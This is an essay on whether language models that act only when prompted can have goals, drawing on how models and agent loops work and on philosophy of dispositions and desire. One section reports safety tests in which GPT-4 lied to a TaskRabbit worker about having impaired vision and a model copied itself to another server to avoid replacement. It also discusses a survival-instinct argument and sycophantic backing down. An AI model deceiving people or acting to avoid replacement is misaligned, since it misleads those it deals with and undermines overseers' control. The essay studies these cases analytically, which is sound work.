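# Can a System That Acts Only When Prompted Still Have Goals?

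## How a prompted model works, and the argument that it has no goals

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. It computes only while responding to an input. Many people, including philosophers and computer scientists, conclude from this that it cannot have goals of its own, and that any aim it appears to pursue belongs to whoever wrote the input. Others think this conclusion is too hasty, since people and animals also spend much of their lives responding to things. The two sides disagree partly about how the model works and partly about what a goal is.

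Whether people accept this inference affects how they interpret the tests developers run on their models for signs of deception or resistance to shutdown. Those who accept it will attribute a worrying result to the prompt, but others may attribute it to the model.

### From prompt to output

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. During training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make the next guess slightly better. The weights stay fixed after training ends.

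*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes the computation in GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose basic design later models largely keep. Suppose the prompt is "Elephants don't play". Software splits this into five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, about four characters on average) and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of 50,257. Each number then becomes a list of 12,288 coordinates, which place the token near others with related uses, and an adjustment marks its position in the sentence. The resulting table passes through 96 processing blocks in sequence. In each block, a step called attention relates every token to the others, so that the processing of a verb can depend on a subject many words back, and a further network transforms the result.

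The final output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, so the same prompt might lead to "chess" on one run and "video games" on another. The program adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token or when the text reaches a maximum length.

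At each step, the model adds one token to the text, drawing xₙ₊₁ from the probability distribution P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ), where x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens so far and θ is the model's weights. The weights stay the same at every step and in every conversation.

During a run, GPT-3's working table alone holds up to 2,048 × 12,288 numbers, about 25 million, but none of the model's internal activity outlasts the run. As Barandiaran and Almendros put it, the system keeps no trace of what it has processed except the text, which goes back in at the next step. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

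### Base models and assistants

The first stage of training, pre-training, produces a base model, which can take any document, such as a recipe, a chess game or a short story, and continue it in a likely way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A good continuation has to fit what each character wants, so a good predictor of text must model the aims of the people in it.

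A base model will also continue a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, which is enough for a crude chatbot. One early method put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Developers now also adjust the weights again, a step called post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify, until the model reliably writes the assistant's side of the dialogue the way they want.

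Marks and colleagues treat the resulting Assistant as something like a character in a story that the model writes. They think it makes sense to speak of the character's goals, but they are less sure about the model's. They leave open whether the model has any agency besides the character's. So when someone asks whether "it" has goals, "it" may refer to the character or the model.

Changing a model's weights differs from changing its prompt, although both can change what it does. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey*, note that a few worked examples in a prompt can teach a large model a new task without altering any of its parameters. A later run without those examples starts from the same weights as before.

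### Sessions and agent loops

The line a user types is often the smallest part of a prompt. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles before the user's first message: general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a description of which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the folder it is working in. Each item has a role, and the roles rank from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant. Engineers call the standing instructions at the top the system prompt. A company that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model typically uses the system prompt to set the bot's name, manner and job.

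When the user replies, the software sends the entire conversation again with the new message at the end. In Codex each request is stateless, meaning that the server does not have to remember the previous one. (Providers do save some intermediate results, but only to avoid recomputing them for a text that begins the same way.) An exchange that feels continuous to the user is therefore a series of separate computations over a lengthening text. The whole series, from first prompt to last output, is called a session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version and continues.

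An agent loop removes the person from most of these steps. If a user asks the model to fix a bug, the model may output a request to read a file. The loop software reads the file, adds its contents to the text and queries the model again. The next output may be a request to run a test, and the software runs it and feeds back the result. Bolin notes that this can go on for hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single message. Control returns to the user when the model outputs a message to them instead of another request.

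Plaat and colleagues distinguish "passive" models, which give output only in response to input, from agents, which have "a degree of autonomy". This contrast fairly describes whole products, but it can mislead about the model inside, which works the same way in both. Each of an agent's hundreds of steps still has a prompt, supplied by the loop that runs the agent, and engineers can have a timer or an incoming email start the first step.

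### Goal, desire, intention

A goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about by varying its means as circumstances change. A chess program that meets each defence with a different attack fits this description at least loosely. A falling stone does not, because it doesn't change course to get around a ledge. Theories differ on what more a goal requires. A desire is a state that inclines its holder, perhaps only weakly, towards some outcome, and it can last a lifetime even if other desires always outweigh it. An intention is a commitment to do a particular thing. Someone can want to learn Greek for thirty years but form the intention only on the day they enrol.

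None of these definitions mentions consciousness, and people disagree about whether they should. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers several theories of desire, including dispositionalism, which holds that wanting something means having the right pattern of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. The narrow version counts dispositions to behave in certain ways and to enter other mental states. The wide version also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system that could feel nothing might not have desires under it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which deals with experiments on lying by language models, defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and does not require human-like consciousness. "Goal" is best understood in the same way, so saying that a model has a goal does not imply that it feels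 anything.

### Gefter's case against goals

The science writer Amanda Gefter presents the sceptical view to a general audience in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026). She examines what researchers typed in two safety tests that famous people have retold as evidence that machines have a will.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told a story about GPT-4 on television and in *The New York Times*. In his account, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked if he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision, and he believed it. Gefter points out that humans had set up nearly all of this, which Harari left out. Their prompt read, in part, "Your task is to hire a human to make a 2Captcha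 account for you," and they supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a payment card. The lie itself does not impress Gefter, because chatbots produce plausible text and bad eyesight is a plausible reason for trouble with captchas.

Alignment Research Center ran the test, and its published transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, supports Gefter's main point and adds some detail. The model could not use a browser, so a researcher did the clicking and typing for it. When its output proposed handing a captcha to another copy of itself, a researcher replaced that with a statement that the hired worker could solve captchas. (Quanta corrected the essay on April 14 because an earlier version had misdescribed how the humans guided the model in this test.) But the model itself produced the excuse and the reasoning just before it, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." Nobody had instructed it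 to lie to the worker, though the prompt had given it a false name. Gefter's explanation accounts well for why the excuse was poor eyesight, but less obviously for why the model's reasoning turned to concealment in the step before. The deception achieved nothing, because the captcha had timed out before the answer was entered.

The other story comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks. In a London lecture in July 2025, he described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, which he took as evidence that it did not want to be shut down. Gefter traces the story to tests by Apollo Research, which checks models for deceptive behaviour. The prompt in those tests gave the model the goal of advancing renewable energy and included the words "Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all cost." The testers also planted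 a company email stating that the firm was dropping renewable energy and replacing the model, and describing how the model might copy itself. Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a different document, a paragraph in Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, so it was Gefter who connected his story to Apollo's prompt.

He also argued to her, without relying on the story, that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it, and so will come to aim at survival even if nobody told it to. Gefter took this to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called it an old argument with a false assumption about intelligence. A person sent to fetch coffee does not begin by hoarding resources and making sure that nobody can stop the errand. In Mitchell's view, people suspect chatbots, but not video generators, of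 a survival instinct because chatbots use language.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told Gefter that a machine would care about its survival only if, like a living cell, it had to keep itself going and was made of parts that could fail and that depended on one another and on the outside world. A language model does not have to keep itself going in this way. In Gefter's phrase, "what it says has no bearing on what it is." On this view, Hinton is wrong that self-preservation could arise as a step towards another goal, because it would have to come before any other goal. Gefter concludes that current systems show no evidence of goals or desires of their own, and says the only AI horror story that would frighten her is one in which a chatbot refuses a task from a researcher.

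Others agree with her, and some make stronger claims. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a language model is an autonomous agent and call the bare system "fully driven by the prompt". Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, compares AI systems to an automated car factory that stands still until a person presses a button. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, writes that today's models "respond only when queried" and describes them as indifferent to shutdown. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, calls it a category mistake to credit a model with autonomously pursuing goals, however capable the model becomes.

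### The argument and three ways to read it

These writers reason in different ways, and none of them sets out the popular inference in so many words. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. A language model acts only when prompted.
2. What acts only when prompted has no goals.
3. So a language model has no goals.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Premise 1 is close to a plain description of how a model runs, provided that "prompted" covers anything that can start the model computing, including tool results and timers. If "prompted" meant "asked by a person", premise 1 would be false of every agent loop from its second step on. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, and people who find that premise obvious can interpret it in quite different ways.

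Some people who argue that a prompted model has no goals are thinking of the gaps between prompts, when the model is a file of numbers on a disk and nothing in it is active. If having a goal requires something to be going on in the system (a plan, a striving, or at least a signal), then an idle model has none. This argument can be called the inactivity reading. It depends on whether a thing can have a goal while nothing is happening in it, and therefore on the idea of a disposition, which is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. By itself, the argument covers only the gaps. Concluding that a model has no goals even during a session requires a further premise, perhaps that something that exists only in bursts can't be a goal.

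Some would deny that a model has goals even if it ran without gaps. If an agent loop ran for a year without a pause, something other than the model would still have started it, and each output would still be a response to some input. On the initiative reading of premise 2, this rules out goals, because a real agent sometimes starts things, and a system that only responds is an instrument, no matter how much it does.

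The remaining objection, the borrowed-aims reading, is that the model's aims come from outside it. In both of Gefter's tests, the prompt contained the goal, and the model would presumably have pursued something else if given a different prompt. Such a system seems to take up whatever goal it is given without being attached to any. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* makes this objection more precise. Training and input determine a model's response, apart from a random draw that supplies no objective. The model's behaviour is therefore consistent with its objective coming entirely from outside, and no experiment the paper reports rules this out.

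However, a goal can come from "outside" in two ways. It can come from the prompt and lapse when the prompt changes (a prompt-supplied goal), or training can fix it in the weights, so that the model pursues it across prompts that neither state nor imply it (a built-in goal). Humans are responsible in both cases, but Gefter's transcripts are evidence only about prompt-supplied goals.

The three readings need separate answers because one can apply to a system when another does not. The year-long loop is never idle, but it may spend the whole year on a task that someone typed in on the first day. A model that received only a greeting and then began copying its weights to another machine would not be following any aim in the prompt, even though it was idle until the greeting came. Similarly, the chatbot that says "Not today" in Gefter's ending has waited for its prompt, but she would still take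 the refusal as a sign that it wanted something.

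## Dispositions: properties a thing has while nothing is happening

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks and no process inside it is pushing it toward breaking. People call it fragile because it would break easily if knocked. If a glass at rest can have a property like that, a model at rest might too. The inactivity reading depends on the assumption that having a goal is a different sort of property.

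### Trigger, manifestation and basis

Fragility is a disposition. The condition that sets off a disposition is its trigger, and the response is its manifestation. When a fragile glass is knocked and breaks, the knock is the trigger and the breaking is the manifestation. Most dispositions also have a basis, a standing feature of the thing that combines with the trigger to cause the response. The basis of the glass's fragility is the way its molecules bond. The glass has this basis all the time, even if it is never knocked and never breaks.

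Gilbert Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that glass "may be brittle without ever being shivered". He thought much of our talk about minds works the same way. A habitual smoker is still a smoker while giving a lecture, and a man fast asleep can know French. Ryle expected the objection that the sleeper can't know French unless some hidden process is going on in him now. He answered in a later chapter that we often know that someone knows French without having found any such process. Finding one would only justify predictions we already have good reason to make.

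Ryle went further than many later philosophers by denying that a statement about a disposition reports any state of affairs, even a hidden one. Someone who thinks every disposition needs a basis can reject this denial and still agree with him about the sleeper, because a basis can be something like a glass's molecular structure, which need not be doing anything.

An early attempt to define dispositions left out idle things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Rudolf Carnap introduced the word "soluble" through a rule that applied only to things someone had put in water. Under this rule, a dry lump of sugar was neither soluble nor insoluble. Carnap accepted this result, but many others saw it as a serious problem, and philosophers eventually turned to defining solubility by what the lump would do if someone put it in water.

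### The simple analysis and its counterexamples

The obvious way to cover the dry lump is the simple conditional analysis:

*x is disposed to M when T if and only if x would M if T occurred.*

Here T is the trigger and M the manifestation. Ryle accepted the analysis, as did many others, but it has counterexamples in both directions.

A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. In an example published in 1994, C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects the touch and immediately cuts the power. As Bird explains in *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), the wire is live as long as nothing touches it, yet it would not conduct if something did. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish because the trigger removes it before it can manifest. A device that works in reverse switches on a dead wire at the first touch, so the wire would conduct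 if touched, although it is dead until then.

A mask blocks the response and leaves the disposition in place. Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992), describes a glass cup with packing inside it. When a cup shatters, a few bonds break first, then the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. The packing prevents the deformation, so a knock would not break the cup, but the glass is as fragile as ever. Bird calls a mask an antidote, because an antidote to a poison leaves the poison unchanged and interferes with its effects on the body.

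A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In Johnston's example, an angel has decided to shatter a gold chalice if anyone drops it. The chalice would shatter if dropped, but it isn't fragile, because the angel would cause the shattering.

David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), repaired the analysis by bringing in the disposition's basis, which is some feature that the thing has in itself, apart from its surroundings. He considers what would happen if the trigger occurred and the thing kept this feature long enough for the response to finish. The thing has the disposition if the trigger and the feature would then together cause the response, without help from any further feature that the thing now lacks. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer would make his glass unbreakable the instant anything struck it. The glass is still fragile on this account, because it would break if it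 were struck and kept its present structure.

The repair does not obviously help with masks, since the packed cup keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. Lewis preferred to include the exception in the trigger, so that a poison, strictly, is something that kills when taken without its antidote. He suspected that this approach and talk of masks differ only in how they describe the same facts. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use the same approach to defend the simple analysis. On their view, the packed cup is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck.

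That fits badly with Lewis's insistence elsewhere that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an unpacked duplicate of the cup is plainly disposed to break when struck. Bird also objects to writing every exception into the trigger. Suppose someone takes dimercaprol, which counteracts arsenic, and a cobra then bites them. The venom kills them because it is poisonous. But if "poisonous" meant "kills in the absence of any antidote to any poison", the venom's being poisonous could not explain the death, because an antidote to arsenic was present.

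### Tendencies with many manifestations, and mere abilities

Ryle warned against treating fairly simple dispositions, such as fragility, as the model for all others. A hard object resists deformation, but it also makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who walks into it. He wrote that Jane Austen had to describe what her heroine did, said and felt in a thousand situations to show the heroine's particular kind of pride, because no single reaction amounted to that pride. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* uses a bank balance as an example. Having money in an account means that the bank is disposed to honour payments up to a certain amount, hand out cash on request, and so on through a very large set of connected if-thens.

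Even a frequent response can mislead us about a disposition of this kind if it is the only one we look at. Ryle's skater insists that the ice will hold, but he shows his doubts by keeping to the edge of the pond and calling his children away from the middle.

A disposition is also more than an ability. Ryle noted that "tends to" implies "can", but not the reverse. If a dog tends to howl at the moon, we should expect it to howl when the moon shines, not merely accept that it might. Similarly, a model that can write a convincing threat for a novelist does not necessarily tend to threaten anybody.

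*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model's capability as a behaviour whose average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even with small changes of wording. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or other steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. Such an average might measure either an ability or a tendency, depending on the prompts. A high score for writing threats would show an ability if the prompts were requests for threats, but a worrying tendency if they were requests for help with a spreadsheet.

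### Weights as the basis, prompts as triggers

A language model's weights persist while nothing is running, like the molecular bonds of the glass, and the prompt is the trigger. The program usually draws tokens at random, so most of the model's dispositions are probabilistic. They still count as dispositions, because on a standard definition the basis and the trigger together need only give the response a particular probability.

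Most dispositions depend on surrounding conditions as well as on a basis, so a file of weights on a disk can be disposed to respond to prompts even though it needs a computer to run it. Lewis also allows that a disposition can belong to two things jointly, so one could instead ascribe the tendency to the weights and the computer together. Both are still there when no prompt is being processed.

A prompt cannot easily act as a fink, because it doesn't change the weights. An engineer would have to build a fink deliberately, for example by writing software that loads different weights as soon as a certain request comes in.

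Masks are much easier to make. Suppose a model tends to flatter its users, and a company stops the flattery by adding a line to the system prompt telling it not to. Another company runs an exact copy of the weights without that line, and that copy still flatters. If exact duplicates have the same dispositions, both copies tend to flatter, and the instruction masks the tendency in one of them. Choi and Gundersen would presumably say that the instructed copy has only a tendency to flatter in the absence of such an instruction. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions about what happens if someone deletes the line, so the difference here does seem to be only a difference in wording.

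The case is less clear when further training, rather than an instruction, has stopped the flattery. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss people who are said to be disposed to follow a rule but whose other dispositions interfere. They argue that this cannot be simple masking, because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person. Bird had earlier said that a bad-tempered man who bites his tongue is bad-tempered throughout, but that is a single act of self-control. If Handfield and Bird are right, a model with a lasting resistance to flattering in its weights may have lost the tendency to flatter. Lewis's account leaves more room for opposed tendencies in one thing, since he accepts that an object can be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, provided that one of these dispositions is finkish.

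A role-play prompt can act as a mimic. If a user asks a model to play a fawning courtier, it will flatter whether or not it has any general tendency to. The comparison with the chalice is imperfect, because the angel does the shattering himself, whereas the courtier's compliments still come from the model's weights. They do manifest a disposition, but it may be only the disposition to play the parts that users request. (Some philosophers think that everything a chatbot says is role play, which is a much larger claim.)

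### Four prompts to one model

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a model tends to give up a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. In each case, the user has asked whether 91 is prime, and the model has correctly answered that it is not, because 91 is 7 times 13. The table lists four ways the text might continue or be set up, with hypothetical results for a model that has the tendency and one that lacks it.

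| Prompt | Model with the tendency | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| The user says the answer is wrong | Backs down in 70 runs out of 100 | Backs down in 10 runs out of 100 |
| The user says thanks and asks about 93 | Has no objection to respond to | Has no objection to respond to |
| The user objects, but the system prompt tells the model to keep correct answers unless it hears an argument | Stands firm | Stands firm |
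| The user objects, and the system prompt tells the model to play a nervous quiz contestant who always gives in | Backs down | Backs down |

An observer who sees only the third prompt might conclude that the model is steadfast, but the instruction may be masking a tendency to give in. An observer who sees only the fourth might conclude that the model gives in easily, but the quiz contestant may be a mimic. The second prompt does not contain the trigger, so the model's polite answer about 93 is not evidence for either conclusion.

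Only the plain objection helps to tell the two possibilities apart, and a single run helps only a little. The model is seven times as likely to back down if it has the tendency (0.7 against 0.1). An observer who initially thought the tendency 5 per cent likely should raise that to about 27 per cent after seeing the model back down once. Standing firm is evidence against the tendency, but a model that has it would still stand firm in 30 runs out of 100.

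More runs help a great deal. A model can be tested repeatedly because responding doesn't change its weights, whereas a glass can be shattered only once. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find out what a model might have said to a different prompt, one can run it on that prompt enough times to estimate the probabilities. Other researchers use a more complicated method, which favours alternatives close to the output the model actually gave. Beckers considers that method useful for some purposes but unnecessary as a general account. If our model backed down in seven runs out of ten, that result would be about 30,000 times as likely at an underlying rate of 70 per cent as at one of 10 per cent.

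Even then, the observer would have learned only how the model responds to one objection to one answer. Perhaps the model is unsure whether 91 is prime, as many people wrongly believe, but would defend the boiling point of water against anyone. Ryle made the same point about a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To tell skill from luck, we look at whether he can do it again when the wind picks up or the target moves. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly looks for patterns across groups of similar benchmark items, because a model may fail a single item due to an unlucky draw or an ambiguous question.

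David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the trigger occurs. On this theory, the number and kinds of objections the observer tries are central. The theory suits models well because it allows for degrees and for the occasional mask. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which cases to count and how heavily to weight them. A model might back down in most arguments about arithmetic and hardly any about history, so its overall rate would depend on the mix of questions.

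The observer could switch the computer off for a week between two of these runs. With the same weights and software, the model would back down as often after the week as before it. There is no more reason to say it lost the tendency in the meantime than to say a glass stops being fragile when nobody is touching it. A system can therefore have dispositions while it is inactive between prompts. It can have goals then too if goals are dispositions of some kind, as Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire would suggest, but that claim needs its own argument.

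## Goals as standing dispositions to act

Ryle counted motives as dispositions. On his account, to say that a man boasted to a stranger out of vanity is to say that the boast fits a pattern, in which he does whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he sees a chance of winning some. It does not mean that a feeling of vanity came first and caused the boast. The man is vain even when he is alone and has nobody to impress. Vanity may lead him to tell a story one day and buy a car the next, hoping for the same outcome from both. This makes vanity much more like a goal than fragility is.

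### Wanting as a disposition

On the simplest theory of this kind, to want something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls this the action-based theory and says it is the most widely held account of desire. Its example is Janet, who craves a yellow mango when she has none in the house and doesn't feel like shopping. She isn't trying to get one, but she would if it were easier.

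The simple version implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter, because she is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering. Most defenders avoid this result by bringing in belief. They hold that to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. On this version, the woman doesn't want to stutter, because she would not take up another method if she came to believe that it caused stuttering. Michael Smith has defended a theory of this sort since the 1980s.

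Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version makes the role of belief more exact. A person desires P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if her beliefs, whatever they are, were true. Suppose she walks to a bakery that has closed, thinking it is open. The walk won't get her any bread, but it would if she were right, so it fits a desire for bread. Stalnaker also defines belief by reference to desire, so one action reveals neither. Someone who knew the bakery had closed and wanted to photograph the shopfront would take the same walk. We can tell them apart by watching what else they do, such as whether they turn back at the boarded window or take out a camera.

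Smith used a case like this to explain how belief and desire differ. When the woman sees that the bakery is boarded up, she tends to stop believing it is open, but she still tends to want bread and to look for it elsewhere.

Other philosophers think that wanting something involves more than dispositions to act. Someone who wants tea will probably make some, but her thoughts will also drift towards tea and she will find the idea of it pleasant. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a profile of dispositions to act, think and feel, and that someone who has only part of the profile is a borderline case. If the same is true of desire, the question of whether a system wants something will sometimes have no yes-or-no answer.

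### The sleeping person

Ben may want a new pair of skates for two or three months before he buys any, and for most of that time the desire has no effect on him. The Encyclopedia calls a desire standing while it is idle and occurrent while it is having some effect. The same distinction applies to goals, which can be standing or active. A goal can be active without determining what a person does, as when someone thinks longingly of bed while making breakfast.

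Sleep and anaesthesia give the clearest cases of goals that are standing and not active, and they supply a reply to the inactivity reading of the argument against goals:

1. A person under a general anaesthetic still has her goals.
2. She is not acting on them, thinking about them or feeling their pull.
3. So a person can have a goal without doing any of these things at the time.
4. What she keeps is a standing structure that would lead her to pursue her goals if she came round.
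5. A model between prompts also keeps a standing structure, which would lead it to respond as it did before if someone prompted it.
6. So the fact that a model is idle does not show that it has no goals.

If a model pursues nothing during its sessions, it has no goals between them either. The argument removes one reason to deny that a model has goals, but it gives no reason to think that a model has any.

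Most people will accept that a patient under anaesthetic keeps her goals. A surgeon who learned halfway through an operation that the patient had refused blood transfusions would not think her refusal had lapsed when the anaesthetic took effect. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe someone whose desires come true during an unconscious sleep. On waking, this person might naturally say that life had improved in the meantime, which would be odd if they had no desires while asleep for events to satisfy.

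Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a so-called standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. The Encyclopedia responds with the example of Nora, who is delighted to notice a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter. The obvious explanation is that she already wanted to try new kinds of tea. One could say instead that she had some underlying feature that produces desires for tea when there are tins about, but it is hard to see why this feature should not itself count as a desire. In any case, denying that standing desires are real gives little support to the inactivity reading, because the denial applies equally to an idle model and a sleeping person, and allows both to have goals once active.

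A more serious difficulty is that brain cells keep firing even in the deepest sleep, whereas nothing happens in a file of weights on a disk. Perhaps this activity sustains the sleeper's goals, in which case the comparison fails.

Medicine comes close to a test of this. In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 18 °C and stop the circulation, and for perhaps half an hour electrodes on the scalp pick up no activity. Patients who recover well still want what they wanted before. If goals needed electrical activity in the brain, these patients would lose every goal they had and then regain exactly the same ones within the hour. It is simpler to say that the goals lasted because the connections between the cells lasted. (Some slow chemistry does continue in a cold brain, so the case is not a perfect match for a disk.)

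Much of the activity in an ordinary sleeping brain keeps the cells alive and the connections in repair. That activity would be needed to preserve Ben's desire but would not be part of it. A disk needs much less upkeep. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks that only a system that has to keep itself going can care about anything, might count this against the disk. But his objection would apply equally to a model that ran day and night, so it concerns what sort of thing a model is rather than the gaps between prompts.

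The comparison with a sleeping person is weakest at the moment of waking. An alarm clock only wakes Ben, whereas a prompt starts the model and very often gives it an aim as well. When the aim comes from the prompt, the stored model had at most a readiness to adopt it. The comparison is much closer when the goal is built into the model.

### Where a model's standing goals would be

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) suggests how the distinction between standing and occurrent states might apply to a language model. Standing representations would be in the weights, and occurrent ones would be in the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a prompt.

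Goldstein and Levinstein make this suggestion about representations and beliefs, in reply to an argument drawn from the philosopher Grace Helton. On her view, a state is a belief only if its holder can change it when strong evidence contradicts it. Nothing a user types can change a model's weights, so a sceptic might conclude that the model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations do change as evidence arrives during a session, so the model might have occurrent beliefs even if whatever is in its weights is too rigid to count as belief.

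The proposal is easier to defend for goals. Someone who learns that the bakery is closed should stop believing it is open, but can reasonably still want bread. Fixed weights are therefore better suited to standing goals than to standing beliefs, though they are still not ideal. People drop goals that turn out to be hopeless or that bore them, and a model with fixed weights cannot carry such a change from one session to the next.

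An agent can also keep part of its standing structure in text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with characters. Each character was a program built around GPT-3.5 and a plain-English file. The file began with a description of the character's job, relationships and goals, and the program added a record of whatever happened to the character. The program used the model to rate each memory's importance, pick out the memories relevant at the moment, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. It could change the plan if something unexpected came up.

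One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plans. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for her desire is a sentence in the file that states what she wants. That sentence leads to the right behaviour and also affects what she attends to, because the program uses her goals to determine whether a new event deserves notice.

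If the researchers had switched Smallville off overnight, the sentence about the party would have stayed in the file, and the program that was going to feed it to the model the next day would still have existed. On narrow dispositionalism, the agent planning the party would still have wanted to give it. Wide versions also count feelings. If she could feel nothing, she would be a borderline case on Schwitzgebel's view, and she would want nothing at all on the hedonic theory, which equates wanting something with being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so.

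A sentence about a desire is not by itself a desire. Grindrod argues that a model's words can be about things in the world because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if he is right, it does not follow that the model performs this mapping intentionally or has any mental states. The overview also finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept that the words alone prove nothing, since their case rests on what the program does with the sentence, which would not be anybody's desire if it lay in a file that nothing ever read.

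They also consider whether the character is only a puppet. A marionette can move in complicated ways, but each movement happens because the puppeteer has that movement in mind. They suggest that a system has desires of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without referring to someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. The party planner seems to pass, because although the researchers wrote her goal, nobody had her separate conversations in mind when they happened. A system can pass this test even if it got its goal from someone else, which the borrowed-aims reading covers.

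Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about a language model without a file and a program around it, because they are not sure its desires are stable enough. Goldstein and Levinstein see stronger evidence in recent coding agents, which split a task into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. They still leave the question open, partly because the user sets the task and nothing carries over from one session to the next.

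### Thermostats, rivers and utility functions

If a goal is only a disposition to bring something about, far too many things may count as having goals. A thermostat is disposed to keep a room at 20 °C, and a river seems disposed to reach the sea.

There is a mathematical version of this worry. Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each option according to how good it is. Let π(s) be whatever a system does in situation s, and for any action a define

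*u(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and u(s, a) = 0 otherwise.*

Any system's behaviour maximises some utility function *u*, because *u* can be defined to reward whatever the system does. A rock maximises the function that rewards lying still, and a program that prints a fixed string of nonsense maximises the function that rewards printing that string. If the system acts at random, *u* can reward its probabilities instead of its actions. So the fact that a model's behaviour maximises some utility function is no evidence that it has a goal.

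But *u* is useless for prediction, because we have to run a program to find out what *u* rewards. If we instead assume that a chess program aims at checkmate, we can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing, even in a position it has never met. Attributing a goal to a system is informative when the attribution is much shorter than a list of the system's behaviour and still predicts new cases correctly. The attribution must also name an outcome that different actions could serve, and *u* doesn't, since it rewards each action simply for being the one the system performs.

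This rules out the rock, and the river can be ruled out too. Water runs downhill wherever it is, which explains why a dammed river may rise and flow round the dam, even though this looks a little like finding another way to the sea. It also explains rivers that never reach the sea, such as the Okavango in southern Africa, which flows inland, spreads out into a swamp in Botswana and mostly evaporates there.

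The thermostat is harder to exclude. It acts in a way that would bring the room to 20 °C if its sensor were right, which very nearly meets Stalnaker's definition. Stalnaker could reply that he was describing only what he called potentially rational agents, but then we would need to know what makes something potentially rational. Daniel Dennett requires that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a piece of engineering would. A thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because a description of its switch fully explains what it does. We could also say that the thermostat has a goal in a very thin sense, but then showing that a language model has a goal in that sense would not be a significant finding.

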